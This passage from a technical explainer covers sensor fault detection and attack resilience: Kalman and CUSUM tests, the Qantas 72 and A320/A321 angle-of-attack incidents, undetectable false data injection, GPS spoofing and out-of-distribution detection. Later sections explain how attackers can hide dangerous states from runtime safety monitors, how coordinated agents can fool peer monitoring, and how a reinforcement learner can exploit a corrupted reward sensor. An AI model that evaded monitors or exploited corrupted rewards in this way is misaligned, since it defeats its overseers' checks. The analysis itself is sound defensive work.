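All of these comparisons use readings from one moment. A navigation filter can also test a reading against the drone's own recent movement. The standard method is the Kalman filter, and PX4 uses a version of it. The filter stores an estimate of the height together with a figure for the estimate's uncertainty, and repeats four steps:

1. It moves the estimate forward with data from the motion sensors, and increases the uncertainty a little.
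2. It subtracts the predicted reading from the actual one. Engineers call this residual the innovation.
3. It squares the innovation and divides it by the variance to be expected, which is the prediction's variance plus the sensor's.
4. If the result is below a limit, it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the innovation. If not, it ignores the reading.

Suppose the filter predicts a height of 40.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the barometer's standard deviation is 1 metre. The expected variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. If the barometer reads 48 metres, the innovation is 8 and the test value is 64 / 1.25 = 51.2, which is over the 0.1% limit of 10.8. With these standard deviations, the filter rejects any reading more than 3.7 metres from the prediction. This check doesn't require a second height sensor, because the filter predicts height from the motion sensors.

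A rejection shows only that the reading and the prediction disagree, and the prediction may be wrong. In one flight that Kabaoglu and Sariel recorded, the autopilot changed the thrust abruptly and the distance sensor showed the drone's height changing with it. The filter discarded the change as an outlier, and its height estimate stayed the same. Comparing the thrust with the distance readings shows that the drone had moved.

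By contrast, the filter accepts a slow drift. In the example above, the filter corrects its estimate by 0.25 / 1.25, or one-fifth, of each innovation. If the barometer is the only height sensor and drifts upwards by 1 centimetre per reading, the estimate follows it, and the innovation settles at 5 centimetres, far below 3.7 metres. At ten readings a second, the estimate is wrong by about 6 metres after a minute, even though no single reading has looked suspicious.

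### Adding up small disagreements

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, can find a drift of this kind. It needs a reference that doesn't follow the drifting sensor, so the drone might use the difference between the barometric and satellite heights, which has a standard deviation of 1.4 metres. After each reading, the software divides the difference by 1.4, subtracts an allowance of 0.5 and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, the software resets it to zero, and if the sum exceeds a limit, say 10, it raises an alarm:

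new sum = max(0, old sum + difference / 1.4 − 0.5)

When both sensors work, the difference averages zero and the allowance keeps pulling the sum back down. If the barometer has drifted to 1.4 metres too high, the sum rises by an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per reading and reaches the limit after about 20 readings, or two seconds. A test of single differences against the 4.7-metre limit would flag only about one in 90 of these readings. It would also raise one false alarm per thousand sound readings, compared with less than one in 100,000 for the sum. A second sum with the sign reversed catches downward drifts.

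These figures assume the noise is independent from one reading to the next. Satellite heights tend to wander over minutes, and a slow wander builds up in the sum as a drift would. A designer can raise the allowance to compensate, but offsets smaller than the allowance (0.7 metres in this example) don't build up.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose down. Less than three minutes later, it did so again. The first movement threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

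The aircraft had three air data units, each of which supplied an angle of attack, and only one was faulty. Its flight computers compared the three values 25 times a second. A simple median would have ignored the faulty unit, but Airbus had a reason not to use one. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both sensors on the right can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with three protections, as ATSB describes:

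- If any value differed from the median by more than a set threshold for over a second, the computer rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 crossed the threshold even briefly, the computer ignored both and used the last good average from memory for 1.2 seconds.
- In normal operation, a rate limiter slowed any fast change in the average.

After the 1.2 seconds, the computer took one new average without comparing it with the median or limiting its rate of change. Airbus had decided that 1.2 seconds was the longest the aircraft could fly on an old value during a sharp manoeuvre, so the computer had to take a new one before it could start another hold.

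Airbus later reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation, with these values:

| Time | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| Less than 1 s later | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26°, the fresh average |
| About 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | falling gradually from 26° |

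Neither spike lasted a full second, so the computer never rejected the unit. The second spike was present when the hold ended, and the computer accepted it. A real angle of 26 degrees would mean the wing had already stalled, so the computers moved the elevators by 10 degrees to push the nose down. The rate limiter then prolonged the error by also slowing the return to the correct value. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the pitch.

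Averaging made the false value more believable. The computers would have switched off the stall protection that supplied 4 of the 10 degrees if the input had been above 30 degrees. The spike was far above that limit, but its average with a normal reading was below it.

The air data unit probably produced the spikes by attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. In the message format, the bit that stands for 45 degrees in an angle of attack stands for 32,768 feet in an altitude, and the bit for 5.625 degrees stands for 4,096 feet. Together they make 50.625 degrees or 36,864 feet, which is close to the aircraft's altitude of 37,000 feet. The flight recorder didn't keep the smaller bits of the angle, which would have held the rest of the altitude. The pattern was clearer for airspeed relative to the speed of sound, where 88% of the spikes, read as altitudes, exactly matched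 the aircraft's altitude at that moment. The ATSB could not establish what had gone wrong inside the unit.

None of the simple checks helped. An angle of 50.6 degrees is within the permitted range of −40 to +90. In any case, the unit seems to have mixed up the labels after its range check, because it also sent out two speed readings above the permitted maximum as valid. It calculated the parity bit after that, so each false message had a correct one. The unit's self-test covered almost every fault its makers had thought of, but it had no test designed to find this one. If the flight computers had repeated the range check on arrival, they would have caught the impossible speeds but not the angle.

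Airbus had added the 1.2-second memory after a test flight in December 1991, when the two sensors on the right were briefly wrong together and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. The engineers reassessed the rule after redesigning it and concluded that it could handle a single unit that produced spikes. The only dangerous case they found was two units failing at once, with a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. They knew that spikes occurred, but in their experience a flight had very few, and the supplier's list of possible faults did not include repeated spikes.

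A330s and A340s, which shared the rule, flew more than 28 million hours, and this is the only known case in which it caused a pitch-down. That record is limited evidence that the rule was safe. The fault that produced the spikes appeared only three times in 128 million hours of operation, so the rule had hardly ever been tested on the input that could make it fail.

The computers rejected the first spike immediately, but the procedure for what to do next failed. That procedure needs testing as much as the rejection rule does. Testers need to check what value replaces the rejected one, how long the system may use it, what happens if another fault arrives in the meantime, and what conditions a reading must meet to be accepted again. Airbus told the investigators that nobody could test every combination of inputs to a system as complex as the flight controls. That is true of the whole system,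 but the rule for the angle of attack is small enough to test alone. At 25 samples a second, about 31,000 short simulations would cover every pair of spikes that each last up to a second and start up to two seconds apart, though the need to test pairs was less obvious before the accident.

The redesigned software still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it no longer has the 1.2-second memory. According to the ATSB, the software makes additional comparisons between the three values and monitors each one for oscillation. If it finds a problem, it rejects the air data unit for the rest of the flight. Qantas had the first version on all its A330s by November 2009.

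### Detectors that learn what normal looks like

An engineer has to think of a fault before writing a rule for it. A learned detector might catch faults that nobody has thought of, because it needs only examples of normal flight. A common type is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs the readings from those numbers. Because it is trained only on normal data, it reconstructs unusual readings badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

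On real flights, such detectors do not clearly beat the older methods. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) compares two autoencoders with CUSUM and with its own method, which measures how much better a model of damaged flight fits the data than a model of healthy flight. The fault was a chipped propeller on a six-rotor drone. The table gives each method's false-alarm rate when it catches a given share of the faults.

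| Method | To catch 80% of faults | To catch 90% | To catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's own method | 20.4% | 46.0% | 69.4% |
| CUSUM | 55.1% | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Plain autoencoder | 41.9% | 75.2% | 91.2% |
| Autoencoder with memory (LSTM) | 71.3% | 85.5% | 94.4% |

The plain autoencoder does better than CUSUM at the lowest detection rate and worse at the other two. The paper describes a 20.4% false alarm rate as acceptable where a miss is worse than a false alarm. That could be true for a monitor that schedules inspections, but hardly for one that aborts landings. The paper also reports detecting 93% of heavier damage cases with only 5% false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the table unless the test was easier. On a second set of flights, with more obvious propeller damage, all four methods did well. The chance that a damaged case got a higher score than a healthy one was 0.991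 for the plain autoencoder, 0.986 for the paper's method, 0.935 for CUSUM and 0.888 for the autoencoder with memory.

These figures may not apply to faulty sensors, because a damaged propeller shakes the whole drone and a drifting barometer does not. Good test data for sensor faults are scarce. *BASiC*, a collection of flights with failing barometers, compasses and other sensors, is entirely simulated. *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026) notes that even the tests on real drones mostly involve hovering or short missions under controlled conditions.

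Kabaoglu and Sariel tried to fill this gap with 1,396 real flights, totalling over 52 hours, in which every fault arose on its own. Experts found nothing wrong in 900 of the flights. They marked errors in the estimated height in 78, amounting to 26 minutes, and saw something odd that they couldn't classify in 141 others. Because any of the sensors could have been faulty, they had to judge by eye, comparing the sensors' readings with one another and with how the drone should move. Their labels mark the stretch of flight in which something was wrong but not exactly when it began, so researchers can use the collection to count misses and false alarms but not to measure detection delay precisely.

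A detector trained on normal data can also miss false readings that look normal, and more data won't fix this. In *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who replaces the readings from one normal journey with those from another. The detector raises no alarm, however far apart the two journeys are, because the false one is also possible. Fang and colleagues add a second network that uses earlier readings that passed the checks to predict what an uncompromised sensor should report now. The system subtracts this prediction from each new reading, much as a Kalman filter does to get the innovation. Against attackers who didn't know about the extra check, the resulting estimates were practically as good as those of a system told which sensors were under attack. Attackers who knew the method could do more damage, and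 limiting that damage required further checks that made the estimates slightly worse when there was no attack.

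## Coherent but false inputs: the limits of cross-checking

An attacker can get past a detector by supplying readings that could have been true, as Fang and colleagues showed with swapped journeys. False readings can also get through by accident in what engineers call a common-mode failure, where one cause corrupts several sensors in the same way. Their readings still agree, so the false value looks more trustworthy than it would from one sensor alone.

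Spare sensors help much less when even a small share of failures have a common cause. Suppose each of two sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on 1 flight in 100 million. But if 5% of failures come from a cause that hits both, such as ice or a bad power supply, both fail on about 5 flights in a million, which is 500 times as often.

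### Two frozen sensors near Perpignan

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, for checks before the airline leasing it returned it to its owner. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, and water had got into two of the three. At 32,000 feet the water froze, and those two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The pilot James Albright reproduces these findings by the French investigators in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (2016).

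Both readings were consistent with cruising flight, so nothing seemed wrong for about 40 minutes. At roughly 3,000 feet, the crew slowed down to see the automatic stall protection take over. An aircraft's angle of attack rises as it slows in level flight, but the two frozen sensors kept reporting the cruise angle, so the protection never engaged. The crew waited for it until the speed had fallen to 99 knots and the stall warning sounded. They then lost control, partly because the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser to its full nose-up position, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

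The sensors were one cause among several. The crew did this check below the 14,000 feet given in Airbus's manual, which left far less room to recover, and they had no specific training for the flight.

Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019), a blog post by the avionics engineer Peter Lemme, describes the accident as two failed sensors outvoting the good one. The findings that Albright reproduces establish that the two frozen sensors disabled the protection, that the monitoring system gave no warning because both had frozen at nearly the same time and angle, and that sensor 3 was working when the stall warning sounded. They support a slightly weaker claim than Lemme's because they do not mention the computers rejecting sensor 3.

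An Airbus A321 that left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board provides better evidence of such a rejection. As on the Qantas A330, the flight computers used sensors 1 and 2 and rejected any unit that disagreed too much. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigator, explains that the A321's computers measured the disagreement from the mean of all three angles.

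During the climb, sensors 1 and 2 froze within about a minute of each other, at roughly 4.5 degrees. The angle at which the stall protection engages falls as the aircraft speeds up, and seven minutes later it had fallen to 4.2 degrees. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the protection engaged and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. Sensor 3 was still measuring the true angle, but about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, its reading differed so much from the two frozen ones that the computers rejected it.

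The crew stopped the descent after losing about 4,000 feet, but one pilot then had to keep pulling back on the sidestick. A fault message was displayed for sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off unit 3, which made no difference. The technicians then looked at the recorded angles and suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. Almost an hour after the upset began, the crew switched off unit 2. This disabled the protection, and the aircraft handled normally again. The manufacturer later examined all three sensors and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage.

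### The same failure on the drone

Suppose a forged satellite signal gives the drone a height of 58.2 metres above the depot when its true height is 50. The navigation filter uses the satellite height to correct the barometer, so the barometric height is soon wrong too, at 57.9 metres. Only the laser gives the correct height, 50.0 metres.

The median of these readings is 57.9 metres. The chi-squared residual test gives a sum of 43.2, above its limit of 13.8, so the software detects a fault. It then repeats the test, leaving out one reading at a time. The sum is 31.2 without the satellite height and 33.6 without the barometer, both above the limit of 10.8, but only 0.045 without the laser. The software therefore rejects the laser reading, which is the only correct one, and adopts a height of 58.05 metres.

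The garden is 20 metres above the depot, so the drone estimates its height as 38 metres when it is 30 metres above the lawn. If it descends at 2 metres a second and is set to start braking 2 metres above the lawn, it will hit the ground after 15 seconds, 3 seconds before it is due to brake.

When a bad pressure setting made the barometer wrong, the same test gave the right answer from almost the same pattern, with two readings close together and one 8 metres away. The readings alone aren't enough to tell the two situations apart. An engineer has to trace where each reading comes from to find out whether the two sensors that agree could be wrong for the same reason.

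### False readings that leave no residual

In the drone example, the laser at least caused an alarm. False readings can also be chosen so that no alarm occurs at all. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for linear systems, in which each reading is a weighted sum of the unknown quantities plus noise:

z = Hx + e

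Here x is the list of unknowns (the state), z is the list of readings, e is the noise, and H is a matrix with a row for each reading and a column for each unknown. A control centre estimates the state by weighted least squares:

x̂ = Gz, where G = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW

W gives more weight to the more precise meters. The centre then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if its length exceeds a threshold.

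Suppose somebody adds false data to the readings in the form Hc, where c is any list of errors. Because GH = (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH), which is the identity matrix, the new estimate is

G(z + Hc) = Gz + GHc = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z + Hc − Hx̂ − Hc = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by exactly c, but the residual has not changed. So if the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, whatever the threshold.

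For the drone, H is a column of three ones, because each converted reading equals the height plus noise. With c = 8 metres, readings of 50.2, 49.9 and 50.0 become 58.2, 57.9 and 58.0. All three rise by the same amount, so the differences between them do not change.

An attacker who wants to falsify one of a power grid's many unknowns usually doesn't need to alter every meter. For example, suppose three stations, A, B and C, have a meter on the line between each pair. In the simplified model that Liu and colleagues use, the flow on a line depends on the difference in voltage angle between its ends. Ignoring units, if A's angle is 0, B's is 5 and C's is 3, the meters show 5 for A–B, 3 for A–C and 2 for B–C. If the attacker changes A–B to 9 and B–C to 6, the three readings are still consistent, but they describe a grid in which B's angle is 9. Changing only one of the meters would leave a mismatch.

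Liu and colleagues proved that an undetectable change always exists if the attacker controls more meters than the total number of meters minus the number of unknowns. With the three meters and two unknowns here, the attacker needs at least two meters. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 was enough in most cases to set one chosen unknown to a chosen false value.

The defender can use the same algebra. If the attacker can't alter the meters on A–B and A–C, those meters determine both angles, and any false reading on B–C will disagree with them. In general, if the protected meters determine the whole state by themselves, c must be zero.

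The result is about the test and doesn't show that grids are easy to attack. An attacker needs the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and outages and is normally available only to control centres. Many meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators may notice something odd. Real grids are also nonlinear, so the match is only approximate on a large grid.

Independent faults hardly ever combine into an error of the form Hc. But a shared cause can produce such an error without anyone intending it, and the residual test can't detect it either.

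### How many corrupted readings a system can tolerate

Suppose a system has n noiseless copies of one measurement. If at most n − 1 are corrupted, at least one is still correct. Any corrupted copy differs from it, so the system can detect that something is wrong. If all n are corrupted, they can all show the same false value. To work out the true value, the system needs a majority of correct copies, so fewer than n/2 can be corrupted.

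| Copies | Corrupted copies it can detect | Corrupted copies it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

A system that carries on when its copies of a reading disagree is safe against fewer corrupted copies than one that stops. With three copies reading 58, 58 and 50, a system that stops at any disagreement is safe against two corrupted copies, while one that takes the majority value and carries on is safe against only one. The Airbus computers carried on, which is often the right choice in an aircraft, because the protection is no use if every small fault switches it off. After the Bilbao incident, Airbus told crews, as an interim measure, to switch off two of the three units to disable the protection deliberately.

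Correcting errors also requires an assumption about how many copies are corrupted, and the readings can't confirm it. Fang and colleagues note that methods that assume an honest majority can perform very badly without one. If the system has independent information about which sources are trustworthy, it can sometimes get an accurate estimate even when more than half are corrupted. For the drone, it would be enough to know that forged satellite signals can't affect the laser.

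### Counting sensors in a moving system

Sensors on a moving machine are rarely exact copies of each other, so engineers check whether the system is observable rather than counting copies. A system is observable if its readings over time are enough to work out its full state. If a drone's state is its height and vertical speed, a height sensor alone makes it observable, because two readings a moment apart also give the speed. A vertical speed sensor alone does not, because the drone could be descending at 2 metres a second from any height.

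A system is k-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any k sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014) showed that an estimator can reconstruct a system's state despite up to q corrupted sensors if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

The number is 2q because two different states can each explain the same readings if a different set of q sensors is corrupted. The two states then differ only on those 2q sensors, so if the remaining sensors would read the same in both states, the readings can't show which one is real. With n copies of one measurement, at least one must remain after 2q are removed, so q must be less than n/2, the same limit as in the table.

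The rule gives less obvious answers when the sensors differ. A drone with three height sensors can tolerate one corrupted sensor. A drone with two height sensors and a vertical speed sensor also has three, but it can't tolerate any, because removing both height sensors leaves only the speed. If the two heights then differ by a constant 8 metres, the speed sensor agrees equally well with both. (It would help against a drift, but the rule has to cover the worst case.)

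### When the safety monitor's own readings are false

Runtime assurance is a common way to use a controller that nobody has fully verified. A monitor hands control to a simpler, verified fallback when the system's state leaves a region called the trigger set. This works only if the monitor can determine the state. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) works out when it can, using the example of a mobile network in which a learned controller balances load between radio cells. Some readings come from phones, which an attacker might own, and others from counters inside the base stations.

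The main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The system is linear and its readings have no noise.
- The switch to the fallback takes no time.
- The attacker controls a fixed set of up to q readings, can give them any value and can influence the learned controller.
- The controller is able to push the system into the states that the attacker can hide.

Under these assumptions, a monitor that intervenes only after the state has left the trigger set can guarantee safety if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. If the system has this property, the monitor can work out the true state, by the result of Fawzi and colleagues. If it doesn't, suppose some dangerous change is visible on only 2q sensors. The attacker cancels it on the q sensors it controls. The change still shows on the other q, but an attack on a safe system could produce the same readings. As with the drone whose barometer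 had the wrong setting, identical readings lead to an identical response. The monitor must not intervene in the safe case, so it doesn't intervene in the dangerous one.

Al-Eryani tested several monitors on a simulated ring of six cells with eight readings. This system can tolerate one corrupted reading, but the attack corrupted two. A load deviation of 1 counts as overload.

| Monitor's rule | Highest true deviation | Switches to the fallback |
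|---|---|---|
| Trust one of the possible explanations (here the attacker's choice) | 52.9 | Never |
| Use ordinary least squares | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Switch when the explanations disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switch when the worst explanation leaves the trigger set | 0.58 | Step 13 |

The last rule never misses a dangerous state as long as the monitor includes the true state among its possible explanations and projects old readings forward to the present. Without that projection, the deviation reached 18.5.

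Under this rule, the drone with readings of 58.2, 57.9 and 50.0 metres would plan its descent for 50 metres, the lowest of the three. That is safe for the garden, but anyone who controls a single reading can now stop the drone whenever they like by setting that reading to a height just above the grass. Al-Eryani reaches the same conclusion for the network, where the attacker can no longer cause an undetected accident but can force the fallback at will.

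With noise, the rule stays safe as long as the noise and the number of corrupted readings are within their assumed bounds. Noise does limit how often the learned controller can run, however. Let γ be the observability margin, which measures how strongly a change relevant to safety still shows up after the removal of the worst 2q sensors. If the noise over the observation window is at most v, and the controller should be free to run up to a deviation of τ₀ while the monitor switches at τ, then

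γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

is the condition for avoiding unnecessary switches. In the simulated network, γ was 0.913, τ₀ was 0.20 and τ was 0.30. Noise of 0.03 gives a requirement of 0.6, which the network meets, but noise of 0.1 gives 2.0, which it doesn't.

The monitor may not need to know the whole state, because it only has to establish which side of the safety limit the system is on. When Al-Eryani defined safety by the total load instead of the load in every cell, the number of tolerable corrupted readings rose from one to three. Defining safety by three particular cells brought no gain. Adding three counters that no phone could falsify helped more, because the monitor could then work out the state from the counters alone, even if all six phone-derived readings were false.

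These numbers come from one small simulated network in a single-author paper, so they shouldn't be applied to other systems. The theorem is more reliable, since its proof is short and half of it rests on an established result. But applying it to an estimated model can give the wrong answer. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's model from simulated measurements, with an error of only 0.14%, the network appeared able to tolerate three corrupted readings instead of one by the standard mathematical test, because the small errors made hidden changes look faintly observable. A designer should therefore require a minimum margin, set by the noise, before counting a change as observable.

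Al-Eryani also applied the argument to groups of software agents that monitor each other by comparing messages. In a simulation with five agents, each agent's score measured how well its report matched what the others expected. When one agent's report was plainly wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Under the coordinated attack, every agent accurately reported what its false data implied, and no score fell below 0.48, even though the system went far beyond its safe limit. Monitors like this need at least one reading from a source other than the agents' messages.

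### Sensors that work differently

The obvious response to common-mode failure is to use sensors that work on different physical principles. Ice that blocks a barometer's air inlet doesn't affect a satellite receiver, and a forged satellite signal doesn't change how long a laser pulse takes to return. But the readings have to stay independent until they are compared. The forgery didn't affect the drone's barometer reading until the navigation filter "corrected" it, so a check should use the uncorrected reading.

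The A320 near Perpignan had a check of this kind. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel burnt. Because two sensors were frozen, the results differed, and a message to check the weight appeared on a cockpit display, but nobody noticed it. The computers compared the right values, but a message about weight gave the crew little reason to suspect a problem with the stall protection.

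Satcom Guru argues for testing each angle-of-attack sensor on its own before comparing it with others. A large constant error, as on the Lion Air flight, would show up during the take-off run, and the sudden change on the Ethiopian flight would have been obvious within seconds. Without such tests, a third sensor might even make the system less available. The argument is convincing for the two 737 crashes, but neither test would have caught the Perpignan sensors when they froze, because their values were correct and not changing quickly. A monitor would have had to detect that they stayed still while the speed changed. An FAA rule requires A320-family aircraft to have flight computers with better monitoring for blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

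### Signatures

A digital signature lets a receiver verify who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. Signing the barometer's readings would stop somebody from inserting invented ones between the barometer and the drone's computer, but it can't help if the barometer itself is wrong, because the barometer will sign the wrong value.

Signatures are also a poor defence when a signal's timing carries the information. Fang and colleagues describe how an attacker can make an object look further away by recording a radar's pulse and sending it back with an extra delay. Galileo, the European satellite system, signs its navigation messages, but a receiver calculates its position from when the signals arrive. An attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals late can shift the calculated position while every signature stays valid.

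An accurate reading can still help an attacker. In the mobile network, phones can create real load and report it correctly. Al-Eryani also simulated this case. The monitor received the true load throughout, and the fallback kept the network safe with up to 2 extra sessions per period but not with 5, because the load was more than it could handle.

### A random movement as a test

An attacker can record a sensor's output while everything is normal and play it back later. The recording has the right noise, the right range and a plausible history. Mo and Sinopoli proposed detecting such replays by having the controller add small random changes to its commands and check that the readings respond to them. An old recording contains responses to earlier changes, so it doesn't match the current ones.

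For example, a hovering drone can move once a second to half a metre above or below its planned height, choosing the direction at random. Each second, the software averages ten height readings, subtracts the planned height and multiplies the result by the commanded offset, +0.5 or −0.5. The product averages 0.25 if the readings are live, because the drone is at the commanded height. If they are a recording, positive and negative products cancel out and the average is close to zero.

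If each reading has independent noise of 1 metre and the software sets its limit at 0.125, then after 30 seconds it misses about 1% of recordings and raises a false alarm in fewer than one in 10,000 sound cases. A smaller movement would disturb the flight less, but the software would take longer to reach an answer.

The test shows only that the readings respond to the drone's current movements. If somebody adds 8 metres to every live reading, the readings still respond and the test passes. The test also passes if an attacker can see the random commands and adds a matching response to the recording. As Al-Eryani points out, the monitor must control some part of the system's movement, which a monitor that only reads data can't do.

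### Forged satellite positions in aviation

RAIM, a satellite receiver's check on its own position, can expose a faulty satellite. But a forger can imitate all the satellites and choose distances that fit one false position exactly. This false data has the form Hc, where c is the shift in position and clock time, so a perfect forgery leaves the residuals unchanged.

Forgery of this kind, called spoofing, has become routine near conflict zones. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and air traffic controllers, reported in September 2024 that the number of flights receiving false signals had risen from about 300 a day in January to about 1,500 a day by August. It counted about 41,000 such flights between mid-July and mid-August. Most of the affected flights landed without harm.

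Jamming, which drowns out satellite signals with noise, is also common. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) reported in 2025 that the rate of GPS signal loss on aircraft rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. A crew usually learns of a lost signal at once, whereas a false position can get into other systems before anyone notices.

In September 2023, OPSGROUP collected reports from crews near Iraq whose inertial navigation had become unreliable too. An inertial system tracks movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers and needs no outside signal, but on many aircraft it is not an independent check because the satellite position regularly corrects it, just as the drone's satellite height corrects its barometer. Some of these crews had to ask air traffic control for headings. Ground radio beacons could still expose the error because they had not taken any correction from the satellites.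 A forged signal that suddenly moves an aircraft's apparent position by 100 kilometres is easy to detect by comparison with its recent path. One that moves it slowly is harder to detect, for the same reason that a Kalman filter follows a drifting barometer.

### Systems that can influence their own measurements

So far the corruption has come from outside the system, but a system that learns from a measurement may also seek out the places where that measurement is wrong. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward after each step and learns to maximise the total. Suppose the drone's operator trains it this way, with a reward for landing close to the centre of the mat. If reflections from a wet patio make the sensor report a perfect landing, the drone may find that the patio gives the highest reward and go there every time, whereas an ordinary drone would be misled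 only when it happened to fly over the patio.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish between the reward a program observes and the true reward, which measures what the designer wanted. They prove that if any combination of true reward and corruption is possible, no way of behaving can guarantee a good result. They measure performance by regret, which is how far the program's total true reward falls short of the best achievable total. In the worst case, every program's regret is at least half the largest regret any program could have.

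The proof uses two worlds in which the drone observes identical rewards, so it behaves the same way in both. Suppose that in one world landing on the mat has a true reward of 1 and landing on the patio has 0, and that in the other world these values are reversed. The best possible total over ten landings is 10 in either world. If the drone lands on the mat seven times, its regret, meaning its shortfall from that total, is 3 in one world and 7 in the other. The two regrets always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Further learning doesn't help because the observations never differ.

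The theorem allows every kind of corruption, but a designer can often rule some out. Everitt and colleagues show that a program can sometimes learn the true reward if it gets information about one situation while it is in another. For instance, a person at the depot could rate a video of the patio landing, and the sensor on the patio can't corrupt that rating. If up to q of the sources that rate a landing may be wrong, more than 2q sources guarantee a correct majority, the same limit as for copies of a sensor.

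A program can choose at random among the options with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. If few of those options are corrupted, the program will usually pick a sound one. But the designer still has to know roughly how many are corrupted, and can't learn that from the observed rewards.

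## Unfamiliar inputs: comparing an input with the training data

Engineers can check a height reading against physical limits, but almost any arrangement of pixels is a possible picture, and the drone has no second camera for comparison. They therefore compare each picture with those the network learned from. A picture unlike these is called out-of-distribution. It may show familiar things under new conditions, such as a lawn in fog (covariate shift), or something the network has no category for, such as a paddling pool (semantic shift).

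An unfamiliar picture may be perfectly accurate, and a false one may look completely ordinary:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The lawn on a sunny day | Yesterday's picture of the lawn, replayed |
| Unfamiliar | The lawn under the first snow | A picture full of noise from a failing camera |

Suppose somebody records the drone's view of an empty lawn and plays it back while a child is standing on the mat. No comparison with the training data can detect the replay, because the picture is sharp, well lit and just like the training pictures. The snow, by contrast, triggers an alarm even though the camera is working and the network might still have found the mat.

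### Highest probability and energy

Suppose the drone's network classifies each patch of ground as mat, grass or water. Its last layer produces one score for each class. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The simplest monitor raises an alarm if the highest probability is below a limit.

This can mislead, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Energy, another common measure, also depends on how large the scores are:

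energy = −ln(e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + e^(score 3))

| Scores for mat, grass, water | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 99.95% | about −10 |
| 3, −5, −6 | 99.95% | about −3 |

In both rows, "mat" leads the other two classes by 8 and 9 points, so the probabilities are identical. But the network's scores are much higher for the first picture. Training tends to raise the score of the correct class, so familiar pictures usually have low (strongly negative) energy. If nearly all ordinary pictures have an energy below −6, a monitor that uses −6 as its limit accepts the first picture and flags the second.

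Energy does not solve the problem on real photographs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set the limits so that 95% of familiar pictures passed. Methods based on class scores, including both of those above, still passed more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures on average.

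### Distance in the network's features

A monitor can also use the features, the numbers in the layer just before the class scores. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies. It works like this:

1. Run the training pictures through the network and record their features.
2. Calculate the average features of each class, which form its centre, and how the features vary around the centres.
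3. For a new picture, calculate the distance to each centre and keep the smallest.

With f for the new picture's features, μ for a class centre and Σ for the covariance matrix, which describes the variation, the squared distance is

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

For example, suppose pictures of mats have only two features, which average 5 and 2. The features vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. A picture with features 5 and 5 has a squared distance of (3/2)² = 2.25, and a picture with features 7 and 2 has a squared distance of (2/0.5)² = 16. The second picture is closer to the centre in ordinary distance, 2 instead of 3, but it is much more unusual because the first feature hardly ever varies by that much.

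### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, can score pictures without using the landing network. The monitor subtracts the rebuilt picture from the original, squares the difference at each pixel and adds the squares. If three pixels have brightnesses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the autoencoder returns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the error is 0 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

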